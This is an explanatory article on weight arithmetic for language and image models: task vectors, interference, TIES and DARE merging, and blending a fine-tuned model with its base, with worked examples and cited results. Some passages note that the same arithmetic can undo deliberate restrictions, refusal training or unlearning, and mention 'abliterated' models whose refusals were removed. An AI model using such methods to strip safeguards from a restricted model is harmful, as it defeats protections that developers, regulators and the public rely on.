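# Restoring capabilities to specialized models by weight arithmetic: task vectors, adapters and model merging

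## Base models, narrowed derivatives and the difference between their weights

Weight arithmetic is a family of methods for changing what a trained neural network can do by adding, subtracting and averaging its weights, the numbers it learned in training, with little or no further training. Engineers use it, among other things, to repair specialized models. A general language model fine-tuned for one job, such as answering questions about insurance claims, often gets worse at other jobs, and weight arithmetic can restore the lost abilities. The same methods apply to models whose developers removed abilities on purpose.

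### Weights, training and derivatives

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by the strength of its connection, called a weight, then adds the products and passes on a result. Networks also contain other learned numbers, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the whole collection parameters. In the literature on combining models, "weights" usually means all of them. A model consists of an architecture, which fixes the number and position of the parameters, and the values of those parameters. An eight-billion-parameter model is stored on disk as little more than eight billion numbers in a fixed order.

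Training sets the values of a model's weights. In each gradient step, the developer runs the network on a batch of examples, scores the output with a loss function (a number that is high when the output is bad), works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which is broad and not yet adapted to any particular use.

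Fine-tuning starts from those finished values and runs more gradient steps on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. A hospital might continue training a general model on radiological images, and a software firm might reward one for code that passes its tests. Fine-tuning usually doesn't add or remove connections. It changes the weights only slightly. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, puts the shift in post-training (everything done to a model after pre-training) at about a thousandth of the weights' norm, which is their overall size taken as one long vector. The shift in pre-training is about a third of the norm.

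The term "base model" has two senses. Bengio and colleagues use it only for the direct product of pre-training. People who merge models use it more loosely, for whatever model a given round of fine-tuning started from, which may itself be a fine-tuned model. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as one of its bases, though Meta had already trained that model to follow instructions. The looser sense is more useful for weight arithmetic, which depends on the weights as they were just before the change being studied.

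A derivative is a model made by changing the weights of a base model. Most public derivatives are on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which traces who builds on whom there, counts a model as derived if it inherits another model's weights. This includes models produced by further training, merging or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), but not models that borrow only another model's architecture or code.

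One base model can have many derivatives, because fine-tuning costs much less than pre-training and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Their small example is an IBM Granite language model with 146 descendants across five generations. Eighteen of these come directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and the rest as quantized copies. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* lists twelve fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which better show the variety. Five come from one project and are meant for instruction-following, multilingual use, mathematics, coding and safety. Another is named "Shark-Tank-Offer-Evaluator", and another is labeled "abliterated", a term hobbyists use for a model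 whose refusals they have removed.

Hugging Face (2026) says its platform now holds more than two million public models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, the largest model family (Fortune, 2026), but Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its platform, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research. The lower figure is safer because it comes from the host's count of its own repositories rather than from the company whose influence is being measured.

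Full fine-tunes of the same base model usually have the same set of parameters with slightly different values, so each weight in one model has a counterpart in every other. This makes it possible to subtract one derivative from another, number by number, and the rest of weight arithmetic depends on being able to do so. If fine-tuning adds new parameters, such as an extra output layer for classification, only the shared part matches. A quantized copy has to be converted back to ordinary precision before it can be compared with the others.

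### How a derivative becomes narrow

A narrowed derivative is a model that began as general and lost general abilities when someone changed its weights. It differs from what Bengio and colleagues call narrow AI, such as a chess program, which is designed for one task from the start.

A model can become narrower as a side effect of being specialized for a task, or because its developer wants to restrict it, as when shaping what it refuses to do. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists among the goals of adaptation both task specialization, which gives up breadth for accuracy in one domain, and the deliberate shaping of refusals.

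This side effect is called catastrophic forgetting, which *CapTrack* (2026) defines as the degradation of earlier knowledge during training on new data. The problem was known long before there were language models to fine-tune. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a method for repairing the damage, cites McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 paper on "catastrophic interference". In outline, forgetting happens because the same weights serve many abilities, while the loss function in fine-tuning scores only the new task. If changing a weight improves answers about insurance but spoils Portuguese grammar, the loss still goes down and the change is kept. *SelfAug* (2025) describes this as the model shifting towards the distribution of the new task and away from that of its pre-training data.

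A specialized model can lose abilities other than factual recall. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned on mathematics can solve a problem but ignore an extra condition, such as using only lowercase letters in the answer, which makes the whole response fail. *CapTrack* argues that most earlier work on forgetting concentrated on stored facts and tested only a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in use, so a developer may not know how narrow a derivative has become.

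Developers deliberately narrow models in two main ways. The first is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen ability. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) cites regulation and ethics as reasons for unlearning, and gives the examples of an image classifier that should not recognise faces or read personal information in pictures. The second is training the model on many requests outside its permitted range and rewarding polite refusals. A bank could use this method to make a customer-service model that refuses everything except questions about accounts.

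Refusal training and unlearning look much the same to an ordinary user, who gets no help either way, but their effects inside the model may be quite different. Refusal training rewards the model for declining, which does not require it to lose the underlying knowledge. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, though whether a particular method does so has to be tested.

Narrowed models also differ in whether anyone relies on an ability being absent. Nobody needs a medical model to be bad at poetry, so restoring that ability is a welcome repair. But when a developer removes an ability because it is dangerous, or because a contract or a regulator requires it, other people may be counting on its absence. Restoring it then defeats a safeguard, even though the arithmetic can be the same as in the medical model.

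### The task vector

Ilharco and colleagues gave the subject its standard vocabulary. Write θ_pre for the weights of a model before fine-tuning and θ_ft for its weights afterwards, each as one long list of *d* numbers. The task vector τ (tau) is the difference between them, taken entry by entry:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

It has exactly as many entries as the model has weights. To use it, take the weights θ of any model with the same architecture, multiply the task vector by a number λ (lambda), the scaling coefficient, and add:

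θ_new = θ + λτ

If θ is the original base and λ is 1, the sum gives back the fine-tuned model. If λ is 0, θ is unchanged. Values in between apply part of the change, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction. The notation varies, but the subtraction is the same. *ResMerge* (2026) writes *W* for the weights and Δ for the difference, while Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, uses α for the scaling coefficient and λ for something else.

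A three-weight model is enough to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a developer fine-tunes this base model to follow instructions and wants to apply half of the resulting change in weights, so λ = 0.5.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, θ_pre | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| After fine-tuning, θ_ft | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| Subtract: τ | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Scale: 0.5 × τ | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
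| Add to the base: θ_new | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.10 |

A hospital fine-tunes the same base model on medical text, producing a second derivative that can no longer follow instructions. Its weights are (0.50, −0.10, 0.40). Adding the whole task vector from the table, with λ = 1, gives (0.60, −0.40, 0.40). The vector is the change that instruction training made in a sibling model, and the hospital hopes that adding it will restore the ability without any instruction training of its own.

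The second weight shows how problems can arise. Medical training raised it by 0.10 from the base, and instruction training lowered it by 0.30. Adding both changes to the base gives −0.40, a value that neither training run produced. Researchers call the resulting loss "interference". A model with billions of weights has a great many such conflicts, and one cannot tell from the formula whether they matter.

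A task vector is the difference between two models' weights, so it depends on which two models are compared. If a lab turns a base model into a chat model and a hospital then turns the chat model into a medical one, subtracting the chat model's weights from the medical model's leaves only the changes from medical training, while subtracting the base model's weights leaves the changes from both chat and medical training.

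A task vector records every change that fine-tuning made to the weights. The difference between a general model and its narrowed derivative therefore includes both the new skill and the damage to old ones, and nothing in the vector distinguishes the two.

Any two models with the same architecture can have their weights subtracted or added, but a shared architecture is not enough for the result to make sense. Networks trained from different random starting values generally use the weight at a given position for unrelated purposes, so adding their weights produces mostly noise. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, identify a shared pre-trained starting point as the most important condition for combining models, so it matters a great deal which base a derivative came from.

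### Operations on weights, and the contrast with retraining

Four operations recur in the literature. Blending takes a weighted average of a narrowed derivative and its base to try to recover general abilities without giving up much of the specialized one. Adding a donor's task vector gives a model a change trained into a different model, as in the hospital example. Subtracting a task vector moves a model away from what a round of fine-tuning taught it, which can weaken an ability or undo a restriction. Attaching or removing an adapter switches on or off a small trained update stored in a separate file from the base weights.

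Blending is a case of the general formula, with the base as θ and λ between 0 and 1. The model in the last row of the table above is the exact midpoint of the models in the first two rows.

The obvious alternative is to train the model again. A developer whose medical model has stopped following instructions can train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, perhaps mixing in some of the original pre-training data so that the model does not forget something else. This changes the same weights and may well give a better model, but outsiders often cannot get a base model's pre-training data. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) points out that adding this data to the fine-tuning set also makes training considerably more expensive. The developer also needs hardware that can hold the model and compute a correction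 for every weight at every step.

Weight arithmetic takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per weight, and it is done only once. For a model with eight billion parameters, that is about 24 billion operations, a small job for an ordinary processor. Crisostomi notes that users can merge models on consumer-grade hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and may need no more skill than choosing a few coefficients. The edit doesn't make the model larger or slower.

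The claim that weight arithmetic works "without data or training" needs qualification, because the method reuses fine-tuning that someone has already done on the donor model, and choosing λ takes some data. Ilharco and colleagues chose it by trying values on held-out examples, which took far less data than a training set. The method also requires access to the weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model that a company offers only through an online service. Once a company publishes the weights, it cannot recall them.

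When a model's weights are public, its limits depend heavily on what else is public. A developer may release a derivative that, by design, handles insurance claims and hardly anything else. Its documentation describes a limited system, and a regulator who tests only that file may find one. The base model is also free to download, as are thousands of other derivatives of it that have different abilities and weights of the same shape. If a stranger can use these files to restore the missing abilities by arithmetic, it is unclear in what sense the narrowed derivative is a separate and limited system, or how well its limits (its separability, for short) hold up against someone who has the other files.

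## Why adding weight differences can add abilities

Crisostomi reports that merging models fine-tuned from one base for different tasks is by far the most popular kind of merging among open-source developers, who can, for instance, combine a coding model with a Japanese one to get a model that codes in Japanese. This is surprising because a neural network is a nonlinear function of its weights. Changing an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so two changes made together need not have the sum of their separate effects, and adding one model's fine-tuning to another could break the second model.

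The usual explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance, and over that distance the network behaves almost linearly. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the tasks, the size of the step and the number of vectors added.

### The straight line between two models

Any interpolation of two models lies on the straight line between their weights. Its weights are αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, where α runs from 0 to 1. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, trace the study of such lines to work by Frankle and colleagues in 2020. Frankle's group trained a network for a short time, split it into two copies and trained the copies separately on the same task. The loss stayed roughly constant all along the line between the two results:

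L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ L(θ_A) ≈ L(θ_B) for every α between 0 and 1

When loss stays low along the straight line between two models' weights, researchers call it linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a solution reached by training. Models fine-tuned from the same base often have this property because they share their pre-training, so averaging their weights often produces a working model.

Strictly, though, the definition covers only models trained on the same task. A medical derivative and an instruction-following derivative have different losses on medical questions, so the loss cannot be constant between them. Zhou and colleagues accordingly found that linear mode connectivity can fail across tasks. But something else held up. They looked at the features, meaning the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and found that these still interpolate. If f_ℓ(θ) stands for the features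 at layer ℓ, then

f_ℓ(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ α f_ℓ(θ_A) + (1 − α) f_ℓ(θ_B)

They named this cross-task linearity. To test it, they fine-tuned small networks on digits rotated by different angles and on separate groups of classes from an image dataset. At α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, they compared the blended network's features with a blend of the two original networks' features. These nearly matched in direction and length, even where the original networks' features clearly differed. In a related test on image classifiers, the accuracy of a model made by averaging three models' weights rose and fell with the accuracy obtained by averaging their outputs.

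Zhou and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuned networks act roughly as linear maps from weights to features. They don't claim this holds for every network, and their attempted proof ties it to how flat the loss is around the models and how close the models' weights are to each other.

### The first-order expansion and where it breaks

Interpolation stays between two models, while addition goes further. The midpoint of two fine-tunes is the base plus half of each task vector, so adding both vectors in full takes the weights twice as far from the base, in the same direction. The standard tool for studying such a step is the first-order Taylor expansion:

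f(x; θ + λτ) ≈ f(x; θ) + λ ∇f(x; θ) · τ

Here f(x; θ) is an output of the network for the input x. The gradient ∇f(x; θ) has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. To predict the effect of a task vector, multiply each of its entries by the matching entry of the gradient, add up the products and multiply by λ. For two task vectors the predictions add:

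f(x; θ + τ_A + τ_B) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ) · τ_A + ∇f(x; θ) · τ_B

As long as the approximation is good, weight arithmetic is also arithmetic on the model's behaviour.

The largest term the expansion omits grows with the square of λ. Doubling λ doubles the predicted effect but quadruples this error, so the approximation eventually fails even if it is accurate for small steps. Adding many vectors has the same effect as raising λ, since the sum of eight perpendicular vectors of equal length is almost three times as long as any one of them. The method remains usable because fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little.

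*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* gives some indirect evidence of where the limit lies. The researchers merged twelve public fine-tunes of a base model, using software that averaged the task vectors instead of summing them. Accuracy barely changed for λ between 0.1 and 1.9 but fell considerably at λ = 10. When they switched the averaging off, accuracy fell quickly within the ordinary range of λ. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, two more elaborate methods that rework the main directions of each layer's update, moved the weights several times further from the base than plain task arithmetic did. With twelve models, they ended 2.36 and 5.36 percentage points below the base on average. These results don't measure the expansion's error directly, but they are what one would expect if long steps leave the region where the expansion holds.

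### Weight disentanglement and interference

The expansion implies only that effects add up. For a merged model to keep both skills, the instruction-following vector must also have little effect on medical questions, and the medical vector must have little effect on everything else. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard introduced a name for this property in 2023, weight disentanglement. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, state it as follows. Take a base θ and several task vectors, each with its own coefficient. The model is disentangled if the sum of all the scaled vectors gives

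- the same output as the base plus task *i*'s scaled vector alone, for any input from task *i*;
- the same output as the base, for any input that belongs to none of the tasks.

This has to hold for every choice of coefficients. Under the first-order expansion, the merged model's output on an input x from task A differs from the A model's output by ∇f(x; θ) · τ_B. This product is the interference from B, and B's vector does not harm performance on A if the product is zero for all of A's inputs.

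A model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can show both cases. Because the output is linear in the weights, the expansion is exact and the gradient is the input, so any error comes from interference. The base weights are (1, 1). Task A has a single example, the input (1, 0), for which the correct output is 3 and the base model outputs 1. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights only in proportion to the input, so training on A ends at (3, 1) and the task vector is (2, 0).

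Task B also has one example, and its correct answer is 0. The example's input has no overlap with task A's input in the first column below, and some overlap in the second. The base model outputs 2 on task B in both cases.

| | Separate inputs | Overlapping inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input for B | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Weights after training on B alone | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| τ_A | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| τ_B | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
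| Base + τ_A + τ_B | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Output on A (right answer 3) | 3 | 2 |
| Output on B (right answer 0) | 0 | 2 |

The merged model gets both tasks right when the inputs are separate. When they overlap, its output on A moves only halfway to the target, and its output on B stays at the base model's value of 2, because τ_A raises it by exactly as much as τ_B lowers it. Changing a common λ doesn't fix B, since the two changes still cancel.

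The model could do both tasks with weights of (3, −3), and training on both examples together would find them. Weight arithmetic could also reach them, with coefficients of 3 for τ_A and 4 for τ_B, but choosing those coefficients requires examples from both tasks. In a real network, steps of three or four times the task vector would also make the expansion less accurate.

### The first addition experiments

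Ilharco and colleagues tested addition in 2022, mostly on CLIP, an image model that classifies a picture by matching it against text descriptions. They fine-tuned it separately on eight datasets, including makes of car, textures, satellite photographs, traffic signs, handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers photographed in the street (SVHN). They added the task vectors to the original CLIP in every combination. Because some tasks are harder than others, they divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task alone. A score of 100% means that the merged model was as accurate as the fine-tuned one.

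Models merged for pairs of tasks scored 98.9% on average, and the best model with all eight vectors added scored 91.2%. The eight vectors were close to perpendicular, which fits the idea that each task used its own set of directions. The largest exceptions were among MNIST, SVHN and the traffic signs, which all involve reading digits.

The 91.2% is for the best model, and smaller versions of CLIP do worse. Liu and colleagues repeated the eight-task addition and got 89.2% with the largest of three versions but 77.6% with the smallest. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives accuracies for each task with that smallest version. Averaged over the eight tasks, unmodified CLIP gets 48.1% right, the merged model 69.0% and the separate fine-tunes 90.5%. Although the average rises, the merged model does worse than unmodified CLIP on two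 tasks whose own vectors were in the sum. Its accuracy falls from 59.6% to 54.9% on car makes and from 63.2% to 55.3% on scene recognition.

Ilharco and colleagues also tried addition on T5, a text model, using task vectors from models that others had trained. They fine-tuned T5 on four text-classification tasks, then tried adding the task vector of each of 427 compatible models from Hugging Face and kept the best according to held-out data. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain is small for a search over 427 candidates, but it shows that a model fine-tuned by someone else can be useful.

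A third experiment used addition to build a model that judges whether Yelp reviews are positive, without using labelled Yelp reviews. The researchers took a sentiment vector trained on labelled Amazon reviews and added the difference between a vector trained on unlabelled Yelp text and one trained on unlabelled Amazon text. On the mid-sized T5, accuracy on Yelp was 92.3% with the Amazon sentiment vector alone, 93.0% with the combination and 93.4% for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. The combination closed more than half of the gap, which was only 1.1 percentage points.

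### Related, unrelated and conflicting tasks

Most of the eight image tasks were largely unrelated, which makes their weight differences easier to combine. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when tasks are related. They trained models to tell odd digits from even ones in coloured images, using the colours to control the relationship between two such tasks.

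In the unrelated pair, colour correlated with whether a digit was odd or even in one dataset but carried no information in the other. In the aligned pair, both datasets used the same colour code for odd and even digits. In the contradictory pair, the second dataset reversed the code, so a model relying on colour in one would be wrong in the other. Li and colleagues added the first task vector in full and scaled the second by whichever λ gave the best total accuracy.

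| Relation between the tasks | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.4 | 91.8% (down 3.1 points) | 88.4% (down 5.7 points) |
| Aligned | 0.2 | 95.6% (no change) | 92.5% (down 3.2 points) |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.5% (down 16.7 points) | 62.5% (down 33.7 points) |

The drops are relative to the models fine-tuned for each task. Guessing would give about 50%, so the vector for the second contradictory task had lost most of its intended effect.

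Li and colleagues then proved a version of this pattern without relying on the first-order expansion. Their proof covers a very simple Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with one layer and one attention head, trained on two-way classification. They write α for the correlation between the tasks, a different quantity from the interpolation weight above. It is zero for unrelated tasks and positive for aligned ones. Adding the second vector then gives a model that does both tasks if

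λ ≥ 1 − α + β

where β is a small constant. Unrelated tasks need slightly more than the whole second vector. The more aligned the tasks are, the less of it the model needs, because the first vector has already done part of the work. Both agree with the best values of λ in the table. The proof guarantees nothing of this kind for contradictory tasks, where the merged models did badly in the experiment too.

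Nobody has extended the proof to a network of realistic depth, and α is not known for a pair of real derivatives. But the result suggests checking, before merging, whether the two fine-tunes taught opposite responses to the same kind of input. If they did, addition is likely to damage at least one of them. An example is a derivative trained to refuse everything outside banking, combined with a donor trained to answer everything.

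Adding task vectors at full strength can also cause problems when the tasks are aligned and their vectors overlap. Damirchi and colleagues give the example of MNIST and SVHN. Each vector contains the ability to recognise digits along with details of its own dataset's style, so adding them applies the shared part twice. In each layer, they find the directions each task vector acts on, then look for directions that stay almost unchanged when projected onto those of one vector and then the other. They treat the part of each vector along these directions as shared and the rest as unique to its task. Using separate coefficients for the shared and unique parts raised average accuracy on the eight image tasks from 69.0% to 73.6%, although accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.3% to 88.5%.

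### TIES and DARE

Most remedies for interference edit the task vectors before adding them. Yadav and colleagues published the best-known one, TIES, in 2023. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* describes it in three steps.

1. **Trim.** In each layer of each task vector, keep only the largest changes, for example the top 10% by size, and set the rest to zero. The idea is that small changes are mostly noise.
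2. **Elect signs.** For each weight, compare the remaining changes across the models and settle on one sign, positive or negative. Set any change with the other sign to zero.
3. **Average.** Average the changes that are left, multiply by λ and add the result to the base.

Suppose three models changed a weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, and all three changes survived trimming. TIES keeps the positive sign and sets the −0.3 to zero. The average over the three models is then 0.2, where plain averaging would have given 0.1. The merged model therefore keeps more of what the two agreeing models learned, but if the third model's skill depended on that weight, TIES has made that skill worse.

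DARE, published by Yu and colleagues in 2024, ignores signs and sizes. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero at random with probability *p*, and divides every surviving entry by 1 − *p*. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *FusionEval*, give the merged weights as

θ_new = θ + λ Σ (1 − z_i) ⊙ τ_i / (1 − p)

where each z_i is a random list of ones (drop) and zeros (keep), and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With *p* = 0.9, a change of 0.002 becomes zero nine times out of ten and 0.02 the tenth time, so that its average is still 0.002. The total effect of a task vector is a sum over a huge number of weights, and random gains and losses in such a sum largely cancel. This helps to explain how a model can keep a skill after losing most of the entries that encoded it. Li and colleagues proved something related for their one-layer Transformer, where deleting small rows of a task vector hardly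 affects the guarantees.

DARE is appealing for merging because two thinned-out vectors rarely change the same weight, only about 1% of the time at *p* = 0.9. The first-order expansion gives a reason to doubt that this helps much, because rescaling preserves the average of every entry and therefore the average of the interference term ∇f(x; θ) · τ_B. To first order, DARE is ordinary task arithmetic with added noise, so any benefit has to come from effects that the expansion leaves out.

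TIES helps on the image tasks, though its record on language models is weaker. In the image comparison by Damirchi and colleagues, it averaged 72.8%, against 69.0% for task arithmetic and 66.0% for averaging the models' weights. It also brought results on car makes and scene recognition back above those of unmodified CLIP.

### Training models so that they combine well

Another approach is to prevent interference during fine-tuning. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard did this by fine-tuning a linearized copy of the network, for which the first-order expansion is exact. According to Liu and colleagues, linearized fine-tuning can double memory use and take two to three times as long.

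Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which they call OrthoReg. They start from an ideal case in which different tasks rely on entirely separate features inside the model, and prove that, to first order, this guarantees disentanglement. They concede that real tasks seldom separate so neatly, so they act on the task vectors instead. While fine-tuning, they add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

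The sum runs over the layers, ΔW is the change to a layer's weight matrix so far, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero only when the columns of ΔW are perpendicular to one another and have length one. The argument for the penalty is that the gradient for an input from task A tends to point along τ_A, as it does exactly in the two-weight model above, so the interference from B depends on the length of τ_B and its angle to τ_A. The penalty limits the length and makes it more likely that the vectors of separately trained models will be perpendicular.

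On the eight image tasks with the largest CLIP, the penalty raised the merged model's accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2% and its normalized score from 89.2% to 100.1%. Liu and colleagues interpret the normalized score as evidence of a near-total absence of interference, but that score also rises when the separate fine-tunes get worse. Dividing accuracy by normalized score suggests that the separate fine-tunes averaged about 94% without the penalty and about 88% with it. For the smallest CLIP, the same rough calculation gives 91% and 78%. If these estimates are right, most of the normalized gain comes from weaker fine-tunes, and plain accuracy is the better measure of improvement. It rose by about one to four points across the methods and model sizes Liu and colleagues tried.

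OrthoReg also has to be in place before the donor's training starts. It can therefore help a company that plans to merge its own models, but not someone trying to restore an ability to a narrowed derivative with already trained donors from Hugging Face.

### How far the gains carry over to language models

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* tested donors of that kind. The study used four base models, two Llama and two Qwen, with three to eight billion parameters. For each base, it merged twelve public fine-tunes in random groups and tested the merged models on sixteen general benchmarks.

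Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their own base, and on average they scored 1.11 percentage points below it, so fine-tuning had slightly narrowed most of these public models. Merging two of them with task arithmetic beat the base 49% of the time. Merges of six or more always beat it, and merging all twelve gave an average gain of 1.02 points. TIES never averaged more than 0.18 points above the base. The researchers suspect this is because its trimming and sign election preserve large changes whether or not they encode anything useful, whereas averaging unrelated changes mostly cancels them and leaves the model close to its base.

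The same cancellation limits what we can conclude from the gain for task arithmetic. An average of twelve nearly perpendicular vectors is short, so the merged model stays close to the base model. The benchmarks tested general ability rather than the tasks the donors had been trained for, and a model could gain a point on them without inheriting any of the donors' skills. In a smaller experiment with three medical and three mathematical fine-tunes of the same Qwen model, the researchers tested the donors' own subjects. Merging all six gave nearly the same scores in each subject as merging only the three models trained for it, at least with the simpler methods. As in the image experiments, largely unrelated skills combined well.

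Cai and colleagues directly measured how much of each skill survives merging. They trained five specialists from each of two Qwen3 base models (four and eight billion parameters), one each for mathematics, code, science, instruction following and external tool use. They then merged each set of five using a range of methods and divided the merged model's score on each skill by the matching specialist's score.

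| | Average retained, 4B | Tool-use score, 4B | Average retained, 8B | Tool-use score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 100% | 66.0 | 100% | 67.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 90.8% | 31.1 | 96.1% | 31.5 |
| TIES | 81.9% | 30.0 | 94.0% | 34.8 |
| DARE | 89.0% | 30.6 | 94.1% | 31.8 |
| Distillation (MOPD) | 89.9% | 66.1 | 95.5% | 66.9 |

Task arithmetic did better on average than either of its refinements at both model sizes. With the smaller model, it even beat the code specialist on one of the two coding benchmarks, scoring 48.2 against 44.4. But the smaller merged model gained almost no tool-use ability, even though the sum included the tool-use vector. It scored 31.1 on tool use, while specialists with no training in tool use scored just under 30.

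Distillation did keep it. In this method, a student model already trained on a mixture of all five subjects writes answers, the specialists judge them word by word, and the student learns from those judgments. Training the smaller student took about ten hours, while task arithmetic took 37 seconds.

These five-way merges are harder than most repairs. Restoring an ability to a narrowed derivative typically involves combining only two vectors, one from the narrowing and one from the donor, and pairs did much better than larger sets in the image experiments. Still, the loss of tool use shows that an ability may not transfer even when others do.

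Researchers cannot yet predict such a loss from the weights. Cai and colleagues checked three possible explanations for the failure of tool use: the size of the merged update, its angle to the tool-use vector, and the amount of sign disagreement. None tracked the scores consistently. TIES is designed to remove sign conflict, yet one TIES merge with less sign conflict than two DARE merges was no better at using tools. Near-perpendicular vectors are also a poor guide. The public fine-tunes in the other study were also nearly perpendicular, and merging two of them was about as likely to hurt as to help. Cai and colleagues recommend choosing a merge by directly testing its tool use and each kind of reasoning.

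## Blending a specialized model with its base

A developer who only wants back what fine-tuning spoiled doesn't need a donor. The base model still has the lost abilities. Blending it with the derivative means taking, for every weight matrix,

W = (1 − α) W_base + α W_ft

Setting α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the base. If Δ = W_ft − W_base, the formula becomes W_base + αΔ, so α plays the same role as the scaling coefficient λ.

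Wortsman and colleagues proposed this method, WiSE-FT, in their 2021 paper *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*. Papers on newer repair methods still use it as a comparison.

The formula doesn't specify a value for α. *Spectral Unforgetting* treats one half as the canonical value, which suits a developer who has no way to test the result. A developer who has tests can make a series of blends, perhaps at steps of 0.1, and test each one on the specialty and on the lost abilities. Testing is nearly all of the work. The specialty usually gets worse as α falls, so the developer has to decide how much of it to give up.

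### Why a blend can keep both abilities

A half-and-half blend often does much better than keeping half of the new skill and recovering half of what was lost, which is what would happen if accuracy changed in proportion to α. A likely reason is that a model's answer depends on which option scores highest, so blending can shrink the right option's lead without changing the answer.

A model's margin is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, and the model is correct when its margin is positive. As long as the first-order expansion holds, the blend's margin is roughly the weighted average of the two models' margins. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

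| | Margin in base | Margin after medical fine-tuning | Margin at α = 0.5 | Correct when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | −1 | +4 | +1.5 | α is above 0.2 |
| Easy maths question | +3 | −1 | +1 | α is below 0.75 |
| Hard maths question | +1 | −4 | −1.5 | α is below 0.2 |

With any α between 0.2 and 0.75, the blended model answers both the medical question and the easy maths question correctly, which neither original model could do. No value of α lets it answer both the medical question and the hard maths question. Blending therefore works best when fine-tuning taught the new task more strongly than needed and damaged the old abilities only moderately. A blend can also score higher than both original models on a benchmark, because it may answer some questions that only the base could answer and others that only the fine-tuned model could.

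### An animal-sound model that stopped following instructions

NatureLM-audio identifies animals from recordings. Its developers made it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about two million steps on sounds paired with text. *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) found that the model had become very sensitive to how users phrased a request. It got 60–80% of species right when asked for only the common name or only the scientific name. When asked for both, its accuracy fell to 6% on a set of marine mammal recordings and 12% on a set of bird recordings. In one failure, the model went off topic and described "male courtship behavior".

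The model had evidently retained the knowledge, since it could give either name separately, but it had lost the base model's ability to handle a slightly unfamiliar instruction. Marincione and colleagues blended the model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and at an α of about 0.7, accuracy on the combined prompt rose from 6% to 45% for marine mammals and from 12% to 63% for birds. Below 0.5, accuracy fell sharply because the blend was losing what fine-tuning had taught the model about sounds.

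The best α depended on the task. In a second test, the model had to identify species from families absent from its training data, choosing from 40 names in the prompt. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications, rose from 0.09 to 0.28, which is still poor. To see where the errors came from, the researchers reduced the task to the two most common species. With α between 0.6 and 1, the model rarely confused the two animals but often gave a name that was not on the list. The invalid answers disappeared as α fell, and an α of about 0.4 gave the best balance.

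NatureLM-audio's fine-tuning is stored as a low-rank adapter, a small update AB that is the product of two thin matrices. For such a model,

(1 − α) W_base + α (W_base + AB) = W_base + αAB

so its owner can blend it with the base by turning down the strength of the adapter, without averaging any files. The accuracy on the original single-name prompts fell steadily as α went down, so the repair did cost some of the specialty. The test on unseen species covers only one dataset of 425 recordings, which Marincione and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

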